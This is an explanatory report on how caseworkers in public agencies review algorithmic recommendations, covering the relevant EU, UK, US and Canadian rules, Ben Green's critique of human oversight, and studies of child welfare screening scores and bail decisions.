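# Caseworker Review of Algorithmic Recommendations in Public Agencies: Oversight, Performance Measures and Bias

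## What is a caseworker asked to do with an algorithmic recommendation?

Public agencies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, how large it should be and whom to investigate. Many of them leave the final decision to a caseworker, a public employee who makes or prepares decisions in individual cases. An algorithmic recommendation is whatever the software gives the caseworker about a case: a score, a category, a proposed decision or a drafted text. The software can range from a fixed set of eligibility rules to a large language model. Officials and researchers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person must act on the output before it takes effect.

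According to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), US benefits agencies say they adopt recommendation software to cut costs, spare staff routine data entry, find fraud, and make decisions faster and more uniform. Caseworkers are asked to catch the software's mistakes. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override, and it is corrective when the recommendation was wrong. A caseworker can also introduce a mistake by overriding a sound recommendation.

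### One application, from form to appeal

A fictitious agency pays a monthly housing allowance to people with an income below €2,000. A mother of one applies. She earns €2,150 and pays a childminder €300. The rules let her deduct childcare costs, so her countable income is €1,850 and she is eligible.

An applicant fills in a form, and software adds her records from the tax office and other public bodies. A program then produces a recommendation, a caseworker reviews it, and the agency sends her a notice of the decision with its reasons. If she disagrees, she can appeal to a hearing officer. This process can contain a distortion, which is a fault in the data, rules or model that systematically pushes recommendations away from the right decision. A clerk's single typing slip is an ordinary error, but a matching program that confuses everyone who shares a name and birth date is a distortion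 because it will repeat the mistake with other applicants who share those details.

Suppose the program attaches another woman's wages to her file, so that her income appears to be far over the limit. Real matches go wrong in less obvious ways. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to UK residents, and in August 2025 it began a large check of claimants against Home Office travel records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. The travel data recorded intentions to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic, over a land border without passport checks, could look as if they had never returned. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families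 wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes one of them, a Belfast mother who flew back to Dublin after a short break in Italy. Each record accurately showed a booking, but HMRC was wrong to treat a missing return flight as a sign of emigration.

Programmers can also introduce errors when they translate the rules into code. One may read "childcare costs" as only the fees paid to a registered nursery. The software then ignores the childminder's fees, computes an income of €2,150 and recommends denial. It will make the same mistake for every parent who uses a childminder until someone corrects the code.

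If the agency uses a statistical model, the distortion may lie in its training data, the past cases from which it derives patterns. Perhaps one district office used to lose documents and denied many eligible people for missing paperwork. A model trained on those decisions will associate the district with denial and give new applicants who live there lower scores. Sparse data can also distort recommendations. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that people with disabilities are often poorly represented in the data developers use to build these systems.

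Finally, a language model may draft a summary of the file for the caseworker and add a claim that isn't in it. For example, if an applicant lists a former partner as her emergency contact, the summary might describe her as living with him. His wages would then count towards her household income.

A caseworker's chance of noticing an error in a recommendation depends on its cause. She can catch a wrong wage record by comparing it with the applicant's payslip, since both are in the file. If the system has recorded a partner who does not exist, she can find the mistake by reading the original form. If the programmer misread a rule, she has to know the rule better than the programmer did to catch the error. She cannot see the effect of skewed training data in a single file, because it shows only across many cases.

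If the caseworker's review misses a distortion, it carries over into the notice. An applicant who reads "income exceeds the limit" cannot tell that the agency left out her childminder costs, so she does not know what to prove. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe benefit notices as often vague or contradictory about the basis of a decision. A letter that is too long can be as bad as one that is too short. HMRC, for example, sent claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions.

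When an applicant appeals a decision, a second person looks at the case, but that person is not always independent of the first. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined a Dutch city where a complaint about a welfare decision goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. A citizen who is still dissatisfied can turn to the municipal ombudsman (a public mediator) or to a civil court.

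### Four kinds of output

A *risk score* estimates how likely an event is, such as a claim being fraudulent or a child coming to harm. It does not specify what to do, and the agency chooses the score at which an investigation begins. A single case can hardly prove a score wrong, because if the scores are accurate, a child will come to harm in about one in ten families with an estimated risk of 10 percent.

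A *proposed decision* is easier to check because it is either right or wrong under the rules. The Dutch city's software, Avola, is a rule engine, a program that applies written eligibility rules to the facts on file. Caseworkers consult its recommendation when they decide whether someone qualifies for welfare.

Other programs produce a *calculated amount*, such as a level of income support or a number of hours of home care. An error in the amount can go unnoticed because the application was still approved. Someone who should receive 30 hours of care a week but gets 20 appears in the agency's statistics as a successful applicant.

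*Drafted text* includes summaries, meeting notes and letters. CARE (2026), a British charity, reports on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, into AI transcription tools that 85 local authorities use in social care. In some cases the tools had put false warnings of suicidal thoughts into official records. A false warning reads as fluently as a true one, and a caseworker can catch it only by checking the recording, the form or their own memory of the conversation. A colleague who opens the file a year later has no memory of the conversation and will probably take the note as fact. The person who signs the note is also responsible for it. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal repercussions for inaccurate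 notes.

### Three roles for the person

Agencies also differ in what they want the caseworker to do with the output. In the *approving* role, the software completes the work and the caseworker keeps or changes the result. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a USDA Food and Nutrition Service memo to US states about the federal food assistance programme, gives an example from Georgia. When a household applies to renew its benefit and has supplied electronic documents for everything it reports, a software robot fills in the case, compares the application with the existing record and flags mismatches. A state employee then reviews the case and renews the benefit, because federal rules reserve eligibility decisions for public staff hired on merit, according to separate guidance from the same agency. The obvious danger of this role is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's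 advice despite available evidence that it is wrong.

A caseworker who is *weighing the advice* forms their own judgement and treats the output as one piece of evidence. Many systems are officially described this way. The Dutch city's public register of algorithms, for example, describes Avola as support for a caseworker who has the final say. A civil society participant in de Troya and colleagues' workshops objected that the register could not show the conditions behind that assurance, such as whether caseworkers were short of time or had to write a justification for quality assurance staff whenever they disagreed with the software. If only disagreement takes extra work, caseworkers can end up approving the output instead of weighing it, without any change in the official description.

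In the third role the caseworker *handles exceptions*. Illinois and New Mexico use robots to process the periodic reports in which SNAP households state that nothing has changed. If a report is incomplete or includes a change, it becomes a task for a caseworker. This saves a lot of reading, but caseworkers never see the reports that the software treats as routine, so they will not catch any errors in them. Texas goes further in one narrow situation. Its robot looks for perfect matches between SNAP files and official death records. When it finds one for a person who lives alone, it updates the case to send a notice of adverse action, so the recipient may be the first person to discover that a match is false.

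Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe another arrangement, in which the person supplies information and the system makes the final decision. This does not meet the definition of a human in the loop, because nobody acts on the output before it takes effect.

The timing of a check matters for the same reason. HMRC knew that travel data could not establish where somebody lived. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs of continuing UK employment before they contacted a claimant, and this removed 12 percent of the matches. For the rollout, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, so the check still took place, but only after the family's payments had stopped. The National Audit Office estimated that 59 percent of the cases investigated in the rollout ended with the claimant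 either confirmed as eligible or removed from the enquiry after a payroll check. Some of those confirmations rested on a telephone call without documents, so the true share of eligible families may be somewhat lower.

### Why caseworkers have discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic explanation for why agencies keep a person in the decision even when rules can run as code. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued that some of their situations are too complicated for a programmed format. Others call for a response to the individual person, because society wants its agencies to show compassion and flexibility as well as impartiality. He also argued that discretion supports workers' self-regard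 and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being, which helps make the welfare state legitimate.

More rules do not necessarily reduce staff discretion. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so extensive and so often revised that staff could consistently follow only the most basic ones. Whoever turns such regulations into software has to resolve the same ambiguities that staff face, but does so once for everyone.

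Language models let software read more than it could before, but they have not removed the need for judgement. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, applied language models to case notes at a Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help show whether a family was progressing towards its agreed goals, but they missed the developments that take social work training to recognise, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with.

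The discretion that lets a caseworker help the mother with the childminder also lets staff undermine a rule they oppose. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to integrate its housing projects by race. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to keep serving their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites. They stretched the provisions for exceptions, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processed everyone else routinely, while other files went missing.

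### Two errors, and an agency in numbers

When an agency wrongly denies a benefit, an eligible household goes without money that the law intended for it. A wrong approval spends public funds on someone who is ineligible, and the agency may later demand repayment. Wrong approvals need not involve dishonesty. HMRC estimated Child Benefit overpayments at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0 percent of spending, and most of the fraud and error arose because claimants had not reported a change in their circumstances.

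The housing allowance agency receives 10,000 applications a month, 7,000 of them from eligible people. All figures for the agency are fictitious, and every application is assumed to have one right answer.

| | Software recommends approval | Software recommends denial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 6,400 | 600 (wrong) | 7,000 |
| Ineligible applicants | 600 (wrong) | 2,400 | 3,000 |
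| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The software is right in 8,800 cases, or 88 percent. Its recommended denials are wrong more often than its recommended approvals, which matters to the reviewer. One recommended denial in five is wrong (600 of 3,000), compared with about one recommended approval in twelve (600 of 7,000). An eligible applicant has an 8.6 percent chance of a recommended denial (600 in 7,000). A real agency could not fill in this table from its own records, because they show what it decided but seldom whether the decision was correct.

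If caseworkers accept every recommendation, the month ends with 600 wrong denials and 600 wrong approvals. Suppose instead that they override 500 of the recommended denials, and 300 of these overrides are corrective. Wrong denials fall to 300, but the other 200 overrides give the allowance to people who do not qualify, so wrong approvals rise to 800. Total errors fall only from 1,200 to 1,100, and whether that is much of an improvement depends on how one weighs denying an eligible family its allowance against paying someone who does not qualify.

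Bias between groups is a systematic difference in errors or treatment between groups whose cases are alike in the relevant respects. Suppose public registers spell the names of 2,000 of the 7,000 eligible applicants in different ways, and record matching fails more often for them. If they receive 300 of the 600 wrong recommendations to deny, their error rate is 15 percent, compared with 6 percent for the other 5,000. The comparison has to be among eligible people because a higher denial rate in one group would not by itself establish bias, since more of its applicants might have incomes over the limit. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that many facial recognition systems used for identity checks work less well for people with darker skin, who then face more denials and a more onerous process to prove who they are.

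The agency has 25 caseworkers, who each spend 6 hours a day on cases, 20 days a month. Together they have 3,000 hours a month, or 18 minutes for each of the 10,000 applications. In that time a caseworker has to open the file, compare the records with the applicant's documents, apply the rules, decide and write down the reasons. Each caseworker handles 20 files a day, with an average of 6 recommended denials and 14 recommended approvals. Slightly more than one recommendation in each group is wrong, but all 20 files look much the same when they arrive.

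## What do laws require of the human reviewer, and is that enough?

The agency's caseworkers have 18 minutes for each file. None of the main legal texts on automated decisions in the EU, the UK, the US or Canada sets a minimum time for a review. They mostly cover whether a person took part in the decision, what powers and training that person had, and what an applicant can demand if nobody took part.

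### When does a score count as the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them, as refusing a benefit does. The exception that matters most to public agencies allows such decisions when they are authorised by a law that also protects the person's rights. In *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes automated decision-making as a decision "without any human involvement". Taken literally, that description would let an agency avoid the rule by having a clerk click "confirm" on every case.

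In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender had then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan almost every time a score was too low. If SCHUFA had been right, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker.

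The ruling concerned two private companies, and the judges set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. But their reasoning seems to cover a fraud score that investigators nearly always follow, even if the staff manual lets them disagree. A high rate of agreement is only weak evidence of strong reliance. The fictitious agency's software is right in 88 percent of cases, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 88 percent of the time. A court would have to look at the other 12 percent of cases to distinguish that reviewer from one who accepts every recommendation.

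The UK has put a similar idea into statute. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

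The same section makes it easier for agencies to decide without a reviewer. An agency may now automate a significant decision unless it relies on one particular legal ground for using the data, or uses sensitive data such as health records without meeting further conditions. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. If the fictitious agency were British, it could probably decide housing allowances from income records with no caseworker involved. Automating disability benefit decisions would be harder because they depend on health data.

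*Humans in the lead*, a 2026 report by the London local government technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that human review has two functions in UK law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right. The ICO gives the two functions different names in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making). "Human involvement" happens while the agency is deciding, and "human intervention" happens afterwards, when the affected person asks for it. The mother whose childminder costs went missing is badly placed to ask, because the only reason in her notice was that her income was too high.

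### What must the reviewer be able to do?

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the ICO's draft guidance, gives the fullest account of meaningful involvement. It says the reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the result, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision. This applies to every decision, and an agency that only spot-checks decides some people's cases with no human involvement.

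The involvement must also come before the agency applies the decision. The draft says that freezing a bank account can be a significant decision. By that reasoning, so can suspending a benefit payment, and a check made after the money has stopped would come too late to count. This matters for arrangements like HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries, in which the payroll check moved to the end. The ICO published the draft for consultation in March 2026 and plans to follow it with a statutory code of practice. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

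The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system, according to activeMind.legal's text of the article. Article 26 requires deployers, such as a benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

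Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so an agency decides how many caseworkers to employ and how many files to give each one. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles and may settle this question there.

These duties do not yet bind any benefits agency. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them. The regulation entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas, which include eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.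 Article 26's wording on competence, training and authority did not change, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

The omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate", and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The omnibus also allows deployers of high-risk systems, including agencies, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Without such data, an agency cannot compare its error rates for different ethnic groups, for example.

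The AI Act and the ICO's draft may not cover the simplest software, which only applies rules written by people. The AI Act's preamble excludes such systems, and under the ICO's draft, merely applying a rule set by a human does not count as a decision by the system. A parent who loses the allowance because a programmer misread "childcare costs" may therefore have less protection under these texts than a parent who gets a bad score from a statistical model.

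In the US, the president's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and ensure human oversight suited to the use. Where appropriate, affected people must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can waive requirements in particular cases. The memorandum is addressed to federal agencies, but state offices decide most applications for programmes such as SNAP.

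Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. Under the 2021 wording, quoted in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the process at the two upper levels must include specific points of human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. The government has since revised the directive.

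| Text | Status | Authority to depart from the output | Time for each case | Staff incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In force in the EU | Not in the article itself | No rule | No rule |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | For benefits, from December 2027 | Required | No rule, though "necessary support" might cover it | No rule |
| *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | In force in the UK | Implied by "meaningful" | No rule | No rule |
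| ICO draft guidance | Draft of March 2026 | Required | Review must precede the decision, no minimum length | No rule |
| M-25-21 | Issued April 2025 for US federal agencies | Oversight and intervention suited to the use | No rule | No rule |
| Canadian directive | 2021 wording | A human makes high-impact decisions | No rule | No rule |

Earlier UK guidance would have filled more of the last column. A 2019 ICO blog post advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a recommendation, according to a summary on the law firm site Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The 2026 draft's chapter on meaningful involvement asks for authority and discretion but contains no equivalent of this advice.

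The fictitious agency could satisfy nearly every entry in the table without changing how a caseworker spends the day. It could train its 25 caseworkers, confirm in writing that they may override, and have each of them open every file. If writing a justification for an override puts a caseworker behind on the day's 20 files, she still has the legal authority to disagree, but she also has a reason not to use it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a related weakness in Article 14. The article requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although much of the bias comes from the system's design and from working conditions that the provider does not control. They doubt that awareness alone is enough and want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into how people use such systems.

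### Green's argument

Green goes further. He thinks that requirements for human oversight can make things worse and that better drafting would not fix them. He begins with a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasize the discretion of the person who decides, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Of the 41, 23 are proposed or enacted laws. Ten others concern US risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare, and come from courts, agencies and the tools' developers. Green found the documents by searching legislation, academic literature and news stories, so the counts may not be typical of all such policies.

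Green's first premise, drawn from the survey, is that governments consider an algorithm acceptable because a human is involved, but rarely cite evidence that the human can oversee it effectively. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing because they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool cannot improve decisions if it is never allowed to change them.

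His next premise is that people cannot perform the oversight asked of them, and he defends it separately for each kind of policy. A ban on solely automated decisions, he argues, covers few of the systems that cause public concern, because a person already makes the final decision in most of them. Where the ban does apply, an agency can avoid it by adding a token reviewer. This objection has weakened somewhat since 2022, because under both the SCHUFA ruling and the new UK test, a decision can count as solely automated even if a human is formally involved.

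Green argues that discretion fails because people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and reject good advice. He cites research on London police, who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and on US judges, who often overrode recommendations to release defendants. He acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors.

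The fictitious agency shows how discretion can do harm. When its caseworkers override recommended denials, total errors fall only if more than half of the overrides are corrective. If 200 of the 500 overrides were corrective instead of 300, errors would rise from 1,200 to 1,300. Caseworkers who picked the 500 files at random would correct about 100 and end with 1,500 errors, so caseworkers can do twice as well as chance and still increase errors. If a wrong denial is twice as bad as a wrong approval, however, the overrides break even when one in three is corrective. Green's judgment that overrides are "detrimental" also depends on some standard of what a good decision is.

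He finds three conditions in the policies that call for meaningful oversight. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. He responds that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, but tend to do it badly. Explanations are supposed to help reviewers understand the algorithm, but in several experiments they made people trust recommendations more, including wrong ones. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output reduce automation bias but don't eliminate it.

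Green relates these findings to a more general point from older research on automation. Agencies buy software because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which he considers harder than making a prediction themselves. This is persuasive for risk scores, since a caseworker has little to check them against, but much weaker for eligibility decisions. If the software attributes another woman's wages to the applicant, the caseworker can use the applicant's payslip to prove it wrong, without having to predict anything. Much of Green's evidence comes from policing, criminal courts and experiments on prediction, and he generalizes from it to government algorithms rather quickly.

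Green's last premise is that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. He argues that they give legislators and the public a false sense of security and shift the blame for the tools' errors. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to use the system. He finds a milder example in Austria's public employment service, which praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

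This premise can hold even if a caseworker catches half the errors. Her review can still serve as an excuse for a tool that should never have gone into use, and she signs the decision. But Green mainly shows that officials use human oversight as a defence. He does not show how often an agency would have rejected or repaired a tool without that defence, which would be much harder to establish.

Green concludes that governments should replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as their main safeguard. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, that the tool improves human decisions, and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The agency could use the tool only after this justification had passed public review and received approval. Green wants agencies to improve or drop any algorithm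 that is too inaccurate to use without frequent overrides.

Some current rules contain parts of Green's proposal. Canada's directive requires agencies to assess a system's impact before using it and to publish the result. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to describe, before they first use a high-risk system, how they will implement human oversight. Neither includes the core of the proposal, which is that an agency must prove its reviewers catch errors. Green's requirement of public approval is a less convincing safeguard against error, because voters may approve a fraud model that wrongly flags members of a small, unpopular group.

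### Can institutions make oversight work?

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute accepts much of the evidence against human overseers but proposes building distrust into the oversight of AI, as democracies do with people in office. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he writes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and that the AI Act gives little guidance on making their work effective. Democracies have long guarded against unreliable ministers and judges through arrangements such as limited terms, public reasons, collective decisions and review by courts.

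He also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. A caseworker who must approve a recommendation before it takes effect provides the first kind, and a hearing officer who reviews a refusal provides the second. Each kind needs different support, so a finding that caseworkers defer to software does not show that every kind of human check will fail.

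Laux's design principles are not evidence that overseers who work under them catch more errors. Green accepts that better training and procedures may help, but says how much they help is an open empirical question. The two differ mostly over what governments should do in the meantime. Green would keep a tool out of use until the agency has evidence that its oversight works, while Laux would design the oversight on the assumption that individual reviewers will fail.

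Such designs take staff time. If the fictitious agency has two caseworkers independently examine every recommended denial, the second reading of 3,000 files at 18 minutes each takes 900 hours, or 30 percent of its caseworkers' total time. Unless the agency hires more people, the time available for the first reading of each file falls from 18 minutes to less than 13.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban take a position between the two. They agree with Green that the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate, and to avoid it if it isn't. Where one is appropriate, they still want a person involved in individual decisions, with real power to change the outcome and the time and support to use it. They also want dedicated jobs for this work and a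 say for benefit recipients from the planning stage until the agency retires the system, which is much more than any of the legal texts demands of a reviewer.

The report acknowledges that existing studies do not establish which forms of oversight work in benefits agencies, and that it is not yet clear what the training should contain. Yet it also states that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, citing Green's article, which argues the opposite. The recommendation may still be sound, since a reviewer with time and power may well do better than the ones Green describes, but it needs other evidence.

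An agency that took Green's condition seriously would have to find out, before launch, what share of its caseworkers' overrides correct a wrong recommendation. Its ordinary records would not show this, so it would need a trial on files for which the correct decision was already known.

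## Do caseworkers notice when a recommendation is wrong?

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused child protection caseworkers to see wrong scores. No agency would deliberately run such a test, since a false score could leave a child in danger.

### The fault at the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and a caseworker decides whether the county should investigate each family. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records on the people named in a report to estimate each child's risk of being removed from the home and of being reported to the hotline again. The caseworker sees only the highest of these estimates, shown as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and the caseworker needs a supervisor's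 approval to close the report without an investigation.

Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated some risk scores as if parts of a family's record did not exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those caseworkers had seen for 11,802 reports in which the law left the decision open.

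The fault made a test possible because it gave the same displayed score to families who should have had different ones. If two families both show a 13 but one should have had an 18, a caseworker who simply follows the tool will treat them alike. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, Allegheny's caseworkers ordered an investigation in almost 60 percent of cases where the score was too low, and in about 30 percent of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to face an investigation whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

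Caseworkers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They treated such scores differently from correct ones only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 percent of all families with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those who had received it by mistake, compared with about 45 percent of all reports, labelled or not.

A recalculated score is still only the model's estimate, so agreement with it does not prove a caseworker right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened after the investigator's visit. They compared investigated families whose displayed scores were between 11 and 15. The county provided services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but to only 15 percent of the rest. This supports the caseworkers' judgement, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they did not visit.

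The study cannot show that anyone noticed the fault. A caseworker who heard something alarming on the phone could order an investigation without thinking that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the screen had listed the facts behind each score, which implies that staff did not discover it. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and some differed only because the county had learned more about the family by the time the researchers recalculated the scores.

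The study also cannot isolate what helped the caseworkers. They could look up the correct values in the records that the tool had misread, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both mattered, but they had no hotline without these advantages for comparison. They leave open whether people hired after 2016 would do as well.

### Staff who discount the score

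A caseworker who never looked at the score would easily pass the Allegheny test, so the county's staff may have resisted wrong scores partly because they gave little weight to scores in general. They did give the scores some attention. Among families whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool was introduced to 71 percent afterwards.

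*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of recorded team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment for an average of about 12 minutes each. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. These teams were supposed to look at the score only after their first discussion, so they had usually formed an opinion by then.

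Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's view. Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the scale unhelpful, and one called them "useless", because the team had to choose between investigating and closing the report. When a very high or low score contradicted the team's view, caseworkers usually explained it away. One team closed a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the family's problems were in the past and the county had already investigated them.

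Some of these explanations were sound. The tool did not read the current report, so its score could not reflect that a parent had just injured a child. Others were guesses, such as caseworkers' assumption that parents' criminal records raised the score, when the tool did not use those records. In all the transcripts, the researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had meant to close the report but reconsidered after seeing a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other. The association between scores and decisions was not statistically significant.

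These teams would probably have rejected an incorrect score of 19 as readily as a correct one. Doing so protects families from the software's mistakes, but it also loses most of the help the software could give in catching the caseworkers' own mistakes. The transcripts come from a single county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew they were being filmed, so other teams may behave differently.

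Caseworkers did notice wrong recommendations in the field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025). In an unnamed US county, teams of about six child protection workers could look up a similar score for a randomly chosen subset of families (total sample 4,681). They did not have to consult or follow the score, but they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they could. *Better Together?* measured outcomes with hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's later decisions. Access to the score reduced hospital visits for child injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29 percent, without changing the overall share of families investigated.

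The teams' written notes suggest how this happened. The score summarised a family's history with child protection, and teams that had it paid more attention to things it left out, such as the new allegation, the other children in the family, and which adult had custody. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases. The teams also identified some children with high scores who later came to little harm. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did at least as well as the algorithm could have alone, but this comparison is imprecise.

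The experiment compares having a score with not having one, so it does not measure how often teams noticed that a score was wrong. It does show that people can add something to a score without following it closely. Staff in this county knew what the algorithm included and had helped to design the tool, whereas many in Douglas County were unsure what went into theirs. This may partly explain the contrast between the two counties, though two are too few to establish it.

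*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports weaker effects in a large county in the western US. Because of a technical limitation, teams could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. When teams had the score, they investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and assigned more of those they did investigate to a less intrusive assessment. Decisions about high-risk families barely changed. The effects faded over time, even as more teams consulted the score.

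This draft should be read with some caution. Its abstract describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool was introduced, but according to its limitations section, unreliable time stamps made that design impossible. Morning and afternoon teams also received somewhat different cases. Vaithianathan has a stake in the subject because she led the development of the tool that Grimon and Mills tested. As in their experiment, the score was either present or absent, so the results provide little evidence about whether caseworkers notice wrong scores.

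### When people override, are they usually right?

Overrides are hard to evaluate because researchers see only the outcome of the decision that was made. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software would have released, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court. Researchers can get around this when cases are assigned at random, because each decision-maker then receives a similar mix of people.

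*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) applied this idea to bail judges, who often see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The paper found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to the 2023 working paper version, the judges worked in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the US, and the outcome was misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new crime.

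To estimate what the algorithm would have achieved, the researchers took all defendants with a risk score below some cutoff. Judges released different shares of this group. The researchers used the trend in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge had released the whole group, as the algorithm would have done. They repeated this for many cutoffs and compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Otherwise, a strict judge would look skilled simply because she released few people.

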